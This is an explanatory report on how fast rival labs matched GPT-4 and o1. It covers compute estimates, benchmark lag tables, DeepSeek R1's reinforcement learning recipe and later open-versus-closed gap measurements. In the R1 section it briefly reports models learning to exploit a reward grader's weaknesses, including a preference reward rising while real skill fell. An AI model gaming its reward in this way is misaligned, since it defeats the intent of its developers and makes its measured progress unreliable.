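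The most important missing number was GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, estimated it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch describes this as a rough estimate based on much less public information than it has for most models. The central figure is 67 times GPT-3's compute and 38 times LLaMA-65B's. With so much less compute, a rival using LLaMA's recipe at LLaMA's scale would have been far behind GPT-4 even if OpenAI had no secret methods.

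### Twelve months to Claude 3 Opus, sixteen to Llama 3.1

Nobody outside OpenAI had a description of GPT-4 to follow, so other labs could only try to match its performance, not replicate the model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows comparisons between models by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, longer than any later model. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

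Claude 3 Opus, from the AI company Anthropic, ended GPT-4's lead. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the change to February 2024. The model's version name carries the date February 29, but Epoch's records put the public release on March 4. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model with a strong claim to match GPT-4 across many kinds of task, on July 23. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the release, which makes the lags much longer if they start there:

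| Starting point | To the release of Claude 3 Opus | To the release of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | Just under 12 months | 16 months |
| End of GPT-4's training, August 2022 | About 19 months | About 23 months |

OpenAI spent those seven months evaluating and adjusting GPT-4, partly with more than 50 outside experts who looked for dangerous behavior. The first row measures how long customers had to wait for an alternative. The second comes closer to measuring OpenAI's lead in knowing how to build such a model, but it is too long, because Anthropic and Meta also finished training their models before releasing them. Llama 3.1's training text includes material from up to the end of 2023, so its training cannot have finished before January 2024. Llama 3.1 therefore finished training between 17 and 23 months after GPT-4. There is no similar evidence of when Claude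 3 Opus finished training.

OpenAI released an improved version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, so any rival seeking the lead in March 2024 had to beat that model too. Claude 3 Opus did so on at least one test. In Epoch AI's trials on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, it scored 48% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 43%. It later also passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. According to a report carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites, versions of GPT-4 had led the Arena ever since the site added the model in May 2023. A composite of benchmarks and the Arena's user votes therefore both show that Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead, and they give roughly the same date.

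Individual tests can give quite different dates. GPQA Diamond's questions were too hard to separate the models of 2023 reliably. In Epoch's trials, Anthropic's earlier Claude 2 scored 35% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, but each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, and random guessing would give 25%. That test alone would suggest that Anthropic caught up in July 2023, only four months after GPT-4's release. The ECI also leaves some doubt, since Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126.0 and the June version 121.8, so a rival could match one version without matching the other.

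Gopher was published 19 months after GPT-3, and OPT-175B 23 months after. The corresponding lags for GPT-4 were 12 and 16 months, even though OpenAI had disclosed much less. Withholding GPT-4's methods did not give OpenAI a longer lead than it had after publishing GPT-3's, but it may still have slowed rivals down. In 2020 few companies were convinced that a large language model was worth the expense. By 2023 several were already training them, and a full description of GPT-4 might have helped them catch up even sooner.

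### How Meta reached GPT-4's level

Llama 2, Meta's first openly released model after the leak, was still far from that level. Meta released it in July 2023 for both commercial and research use, and its largest version had 70 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, calls it the first open model that approached the frontier. That seems generous, since Llama 2 scored 25% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's trials, no better than guessing, and used about one twenty-sixth of Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4's compute.

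A year later Meta described its next models in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest, released as Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 50 times as many as for Llama 2. The model has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 52 times as many tokens, so most of the 120-fold increase in compute since 2020 came from training on more text.

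Meta's researchers deliberately chose familiar methods. They built a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, rather than a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of them, because they expected dense training to be more stable. In the later stages of training, they had the model imitate good answers, generated several answers to a question and kept the best, and trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They avoided more complex reinforcement learning, which they considered less stable and harder to scale. Meta attributes its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger-scale training, and says the architecture differs little from that of earlier Llama models.

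To prepare the training data, the researchers wrote their own software to extract text from web pages, taking particular care with mathematics and code. They removed duplicates at three levels: repeated web addresses, nearly identical documents, and lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. They used Llama 2 to label whether documents met written quality standards, then trained smaller, faster models on those labels and applied them to the whole collection. The final mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. They chose these proportions by training small models on different mixes and using the results to predict how a large model would perform.

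They also repeated DeepMind's budget experiment on their own data, with compute budgets of up to 10²² operations. Extrapolated to the full budget, the trend pointed to a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what they built. This is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio, so the best ratio evidently varies with the data or the scale. Small errors in the ratio would have made little difference, because loss changes more slowly around its minimum as the budget grows. The team then used compute to predict the probability of the correct answer on a benchmark, and used that probability to predict accuracy. The forecast for one science test was only slightly too low, although it extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute.

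OpenAI had made similar forecasts for GPT-4 and kept the underlying methods secret. Sixteen months later, Meta was able to produce and publish its own version of those methods. Its description still leaves out the training text, and many teams would struggle with the engineering. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic alone takes about 67 days. Meta logged 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips and 72 caused by the chips' memory.

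Meta's own tests show what it got for this effort:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
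| Finding several facts in a long text | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.8 |

Across all 16 results, Llama 3.1 beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14, tied on one and lost on one. That version was only six months old. The 16-month lag is measured from the original GPT-4, which Llama 3.1 had somewhat surpassed. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Llama 3.1 on several of the harder tests. There is little sign that Meta tilted the comparison in its favor. Epoch AI measured Llama 3.1 at 51% on GPQA Diamond, close to Meta's figure, and scored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lower than Meta had.

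Meta probably used more compute to match GPT-4 than OpenAI used to train it. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 1.8 times Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4, or 0.9 to 4.6 times across Epoch's interval. Meta's model was also somewhat better than the original GPT-4, so the ratio does not directly measure how efficient each company's methods were. Meta could have been as efficient as OpenAI, or it could have made up for worse methods by buying more chips.

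### Open and closed models in 2024

By the end of 2024, Epoch AI had tested many open and closed models in the same way. It gave them GPQA Diamond questions with one standard prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final letter, and recorded the average accuracy with its standard error. Next to each score it listed the release date, the terms of access and, where possible, the training compute. These records make it possible to take the score of a leading closed model and look for an open-weight model that reached it later:

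| Closed model and score | Open-weight model at the same level or above | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version: 33% | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024: 33% | At most 10 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023: 43% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, June 2024: 43% | At most 7 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024: 48% | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 51% | At most 5 months |

The lags are upper limits because another open-weight model may have reached the same score sooner. Counting from GPT-4's original release instead of the June version would add three months to the first lag. The apparent narrowing is tentative because it rests on one benchmark, and a difference of three percentage points is within the uncertainty of the scores.

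The lag was longer when measured by training compute. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B came close to Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 in June 2024, with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Llama 3.1 passed that estimate in July, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Open-weight models had caught up on GPQA Diamond earlier and with much less compute. Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 38% in April 2024 with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a third of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used only 1.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, about a sixteenth of the estimate. Some of this reduction in compute must reflect better methods and data that several developers had access to by 2024. But DeepSeek had specialized its model in code, and a high score on one set of science questions does not mean it matched GPT-4 in general.

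WeirdML, a different kind of test, supports the longer estimates. It asks models to write programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems, so they can rely less on remembered answers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports its developer's tests of historical models, in which open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so, 13 months after the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparison starts with that version because the original could not take in enough text at once to attempt the tasks.

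In 2024 an open-weight model might trail a closed one by five months or by sixteen, depending on the test and on which closed model it was compared with. Using the ECI, which averages over many tests, Epoch later estimated the typical lag at three months, and then at four months for the period since January 2026. Near the end of 2024 the gap on difficult problems was wide again. OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest level of MATH.

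## Reproducing OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, 2024–2025

OpenAI's o1 is a better test than GPT-3 or GPT-4 of whether secrecy protects a lead. OpenAI had published most of its method for building GPT-3, and GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, which other developers already understood. o1 relied on a new kind of training that OpenAI did not describe in any detail, so rivals could not match it just by buying more chips and following published instructions.

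### What OpenAI disclosed in September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, in the post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The post explained in general terms that the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to make those chains more productive. The model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

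Two charts showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with both the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the compute the model used to answer. Both charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required repeatedly multiplying the compute. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64, and to 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

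Those scores belong to the full o1, which OpenAI was still preparing for release. With one attempt per problem, o1-preview solved 44.6%.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, reinforcement learning algorithm, training questions or method of scoring answers. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, so it could not train the model to make them presentable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival that collected the raw chains could have trained its own model to imitate them.

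The post included a few full examples from o1-preview, so outsiders knew what the finished product looked like. They could also work out a good deal from the wording. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes one such attempt. It concluded that o1 had learned to search within a single chain of text rather than using a separate search program to explore many possible solutions. This was a guess, but it was useful because it pointed rivals toward the simplest version of the idea. Rivals also knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and kept improving with more compute.

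### The parts that were already public

In 2022, two years before o1, researchers found that language models give better answers if the prompt asks them to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialized extension of that technique.

Developers also knew that they could improve accuracy by using more compute on each answer. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give the example of Minerva, a Google model from 2022. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers had it solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. o1 introduced a way to keep improving answers with extra compute.

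The reinforcement learning algorithms were public too. OpenAI researchers had published the standard one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in 2017. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published an alternative that needs fewer computing resources, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in a paper on mathematical reasoning.

However, no one had publicly shown that combining these parts at large scale would produce something like o1. It was unclear whether a model needed human-written examples of good reasoning, a second model to grade each intermediate step, or some form of explicit search, and a rival that guessed wrong could have wasted months.

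### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Anyone could download the weights, and the company explained its method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it later revised and expanded. The paper describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which also learned from written examples.

Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model DeepSeek had released in December 2024. This mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training text runs up to July 2024, before o1 existed, but it included web pages with answers from earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of copying. The training text also contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce some correct solutions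 for reinforcement learning to build on.

DeepSeek then gave the model questions whose answers a computer could check. The revised paper lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, and a program compared it with the correct one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the computer ran the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

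DeepSeek gave a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but no reward for particular reasoning steps. It did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning because it had found that, in long training runs, the model learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of solving the problem.

GRPO turns these rewards into changes to the model's parameters. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The algorithm then gives each answer a number called its advantage:

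Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose all 16 answers have the correct format, so that only correctness matters, and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. The training program then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

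The size of the correction depends on how hard the question is for the model at that point:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | No difference to learn from | No difference to learn from |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. So the method needs hard questions and a base model that sometimes gets them right.

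The full objective also limits how far the model can move in one update:

J = average over the group of [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL]

ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function stops the algorithm from rewarding increases in that ratio beyond 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a very small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which left the model free to change a great deal over the whole run.

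PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the model may later reverse its conclusions. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question as its baseline. But GRPO was probably not essential. DeepSeek found in a test on a smaller model that, with a common default setting, PPO did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. A rival without GRPO would have needed more compute and some trial and error, but it could probably have reached a similar result.

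R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The answers also grew longer. Words such as "wait," "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although no one had trained the model on examples of self-correction at this stage.

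DeepSeek's choices also contributed to what the paper presents as the model's own development. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the company raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The base model's pretraining text also contained plenty of human reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have made existing reasoning patterns much more common and more useful rather than creating them.

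### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, again starting from the V3 base model.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought. To make them, it collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and had people check the results. In the second stage, it ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the output more readable.

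In the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model answer many questions several times and kept only the correct, readable answers. It then did another round of fine-tuning on about 600,000 of these answers and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. The last stage was reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and on general requests. A network trained on preferences between answers supplied the reward for the general requests.

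According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, the order in which rewards are introduced matters. Early reasoning skills are fragile, so DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards until those skills were secure. Even then, it used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In one experiment that used a preference reward for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

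The scores after each stage show what the extra work achieved:

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first reinforcement learning | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
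| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did nearly as well as R1 on the AIME and better on the science questions. The later training stages mainly made the model more useful to ordinary users, though they also improved its programming considerably. So the central discovery was quite simple, but turning it into a good product took many smaller decisions. For example, DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which let an answer become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. DeepSeek found that a low limit hurt performance and a high one risked instability. An outsider would probably have had to find the right value by experiment.

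### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated December 17, 2024. It had trouble accessing that model from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports:

| Test | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
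| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 and o1 were about equal in mathematics and competitive programming. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. o1 was better at science questions and at editing code, and it answered many more obscure factual questions correctly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run. R1 came closest to o1 on tasks where a program could quickly check the answers.

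Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain R1's results. DeepSeek removed text that shared sequences of ten words or symbols with the test questions, though it concedes that this would miss paraphrases. R1's pretraining text ends after the 2024 AIME but before China's 2024 national high-school math olympiad. R1 scored 78.8% on the olympiad problems, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 10.8% for GPT-4o.

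On January 24, 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in Chatbot Arena's user ratings, after the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

### The cost, and the peer-reviewed version

The revised paper lists the costs of the stages after pretraining. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

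That figure leaves out the cost of the base model, which is by far the largest omission, as well as salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. But it does show how little a lab with a strong base model had to spend on the final runs. Those two runs together took less than 12 of the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Most of that time must have gone into other work, such as finishing the base model, writing software, collecting questions and finding out which methods worked.

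The low cost also helps explain why rivals matched o1 so much faster than GPT-4. To reach GPT-4's level, Meta had to pay for an enormous new pretraining run. To approach o1, DeepSeek could start from a model it already had and test the idea on a small model first. A new method may give its developer a large advantage, but if the method costs little to try, rivals can catch up without spending much once they know roughly what to do.

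In September 2025, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning, rather than large-scale human annotation. They added that the method remains difficult to extend to tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can identify a good answer.

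The peer-reviewed journal version does not report an independent repetition of the full training run. But outsiders started testing the method immediately. Jiayi Pan and colleagues posted the code for TinyZero, a small-scale reproduction of R1-Zero, by January 24, four days after R1's release. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) cites TinyZero with that date.

### Several laboratories within a few months

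DeepSeek was one of several developers to produce a reasoning model that winter:

| Date | Developer | Model or report |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview |
| October 2024 | Academic researchers | First report of the "O1 Replication Journey" |
| November 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen team | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1-Zero and R1 |
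| January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 |
| March 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen team | QwQ-32B |

Not all of these models were as good as o1, and their release dates do not show how developers built them. But the report titles listed in *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) suggest a common method, reinforcement learning. Moonshot, a Chinese company, called its paper "Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs," and the Qwen team announced QwQ-32B with the phrase "Embracing the power of reinforcement learning."

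In late January 2025, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, publicly congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. His view carries weight because he knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and had little to gain from admitting that a competitor had found some of the same ideas. But he did not say DeepSeek had found all of them, and OpenAI still had not published its method, so outsiders could not check how closely DeepSeek's resembled it. In the terms used here, R1 matched o1 on some tests, but nobody can call it a replication.

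Every rival model in the table came out after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. Even if the developers found the details independently, they knew that a working method existed and roughly where to look for it. DeepSeek had published GRPO and was applying reinforcement learning to mathematics before o1 appeared, so it might have developed R1 without OpenAI's example. It would probably have taken longer, but there is no good way to tell how much.

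The timing suggests the field was ready for this method. By late 2024 several companies had base models that could sometimes solve hard problems, which the training requires, and the algorithms were in public papers. OpenAI was first to show that combining the two worked. It kept the details secret, but selling the product meant revealing that the combination existed.

### What the 4.3 months measure

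OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and R1 followed 130 days (4.3 months) later, on January 20, 2025. Like the earlier lags, this one depends on which models and tests are compared.

OpenAI's best model in September was the unreleased o1, which solved 74.4% of the AIME problems, 30 percentage points more than o1-preview. R1 solved 79.8%, more than either model, so the 4.3-month lag in mathematics holds even against the stronger one. It does not hold on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%, below both o1-preview (73.3%) and the unreleased o1 (77.3%). If the count starts from the December version of o1, whose mathematics scores R1 equaled, the lag is 34 days.

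Reasoning models are also hard to compare because their scores depend on how much computation they use to answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 93% on the AIME by choosing among 1,000 attempts per problem, whereas R1's 79.8% is its average for a single attempt. Two models can perform equally well with one amount of computation and very differently with another, so a fair comparison would have to give both the same amount.

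The release dates are also weak evidence of how far ahead OpenAI was internally. It must have finished training some version of o1 before September, but it has not said how long before. In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, it announced a successor, o3, which it released the following April. So when DeepSeek matched the level OpenAI had shown publicly four months earlier, OpenAI was already testing a better model.

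R1 compares least favorably with closed models on WeirdML, the test built around unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, but one that did not catch up with the closed reasoning models on these tasks. DeepSeek's improved version of May 2025 came closer but still fell short of o1. By that summer, newer Chinese models had roughly matched DeepSeek but not surpassed it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched o1's advance on WeirdML.

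WeirdML's tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them directly. R1 was also weaker than o1 at editing code. R1 may have matched o1 on the kinds of problems DeepSeek used for training while trailing it on less familiar ones. The evidence is thin, since WeirdML had only 19 tasks at the time and its developer called the conclusions tentative. The comparison also covers only open-weight models, so it cannot show how long Google, Anthropic or other developers of closed models took to reach o1's level.

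## How far behind rivals are in 2025 and 2026

The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and R1 is a single measurement. Several groups have since compared many models at once to get a more reliable estimate. Their estimates for 2026 still range from about two to ten months, partly because they use different tests and count the months differently.

### Turning scores into months

The ECI combines many benchmarks because no single one can cover several years of models. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them.

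Epoch AI used the ECI to compute a lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked back through the closed models that had once held the top score:

lag on day *t* = *t* − (the latest day on which the leading model was not significantly better than day *t*'s best open-weight model)

The average over all these days was four months.

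The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly". An ECI score is uncertain, because a slightly different set of benchmark results would have produced a different score. Epoch estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new dataset at random from the existing results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score. If the open-weight model beats the old leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

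This rule favors the follower, because a closed model can come out ahead in 94 of 100 samples and still count as matched. If Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

The gap in points, which doesn't depend on the 5% rule, averaged 8 over the same days, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. OpenAI took 8.5 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart. An open-weight model therefore takes roughly four months to become hard to distinguish statistically from an earlier leader, and closer to six or seven to equal it.

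For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The increase to four months and 8 points is small, and the newer figures cover only five months, compared with nearly three years for the earlier ones.

### Kimi K2.6 and the choice of a starting date

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on April 20, 2026. Epoch's table gives it a score of 151.60, which falls between those of two earlier closed leaders:

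| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Time before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 | 8.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | March 17, 2026 | 148.74 | 1.1 months |

Kimi K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 and scored somewhat higher, so 8.4 months overstates its lag behind closed models. The first closed model to score above Kimi was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before it. Five months understates the lag, because Kimi didn't match Gemini 3 Pro's score. If closed models improved at a steady rate between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they reached Kimi's level in late September 2025, which makes the lag 6.8 months.

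Kimi K2.6 also outscored GPT-5.4 mini, which was only a month old. That comparison doesn't show how far Kimi K2.6 was behind the frontier, because OpenAI was already selling much better models when it released this smaller one.

Epoch's rule is closest to the five-month count, and its allowance for uncertainty can shorten the lag further. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's is 150.8 to 161.4, so Kimi probably counts as a match for Gemini 3 Pro too. But Epoch averages the lag over every day, not just release days, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release, the lag grew from five months when Kimi came out to 6.3 months by May 28, the end of Epoch's window.

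Followers can look much closer when the lag is measured on release day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models across a range of tests. For each open-weight model that set a new open record, it measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. These lags apply only on the day of release and treat equal scores as a full match. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

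### Public tests show about half the lag of private ones

The WeirdML team compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026. Nine were public and eight were private, meaning their developers keep the questions off the internet. For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open-weight model did. This produced about 110 usable lags.

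Open-weight models were four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

The team had to decide which date each lag belongs to. Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 after 16 months, for example, and that lag could be assigned to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, or to July 2024, when Llama 3.1 was. A forward-looking gap is assigned to the earlier date and measures how long the newest closed model at that time would stay ahead. A backward-looking gap is assigned to the later date and measures the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched.

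The forward-looking question is usually more interesting, but nobody can answer it yet for the newest models. An average of the forward-looking gaps for closed models released in the past year can include only those that rivals matched quickly, so the lag appears to shrink even if nothing has changed. The WeirdML analysis used backward-looking gaps to avoid this. The drawback is that a sudden leap by a closed model doesn't affect the result until an open-weight model matches it, perhaps a year later. A model can also get a long lag for being the first open-weight model to cross an old threshold, even if its score is close to that of a much newer closed model.

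Public benchmarks favor followers because a developer can prepare for them. The questions may end up in the training text by accident, or the developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Keeping the questions private prevents accidental inclusion and makes it harder to build similar tasks. Closed developers can prepare too, but the leading ones have more business customers and get more feedback from real use, so they may rely less on benchmark scores to guide their work. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag is even longer on real tasks than on private tests, though it has not measured this directly.

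Some of the difference may come from the testing. To protect private questions, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data, and a host's copy sometimes works slightly worse than the original. Closed developers have also had more exposure to some of the private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and testers have to send questions to a closed developer's servers to test its model. These effects would make the private lag look longer than it is. The team also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make the first judgment on which thresholds to accept, and overruled it in several cases. These problems make the exact number of months more doubtful than the direction of the difference.

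### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, runs open-weight models on servers it controls, so hosting problems cannot explain its results. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, and it committed to that set of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly.

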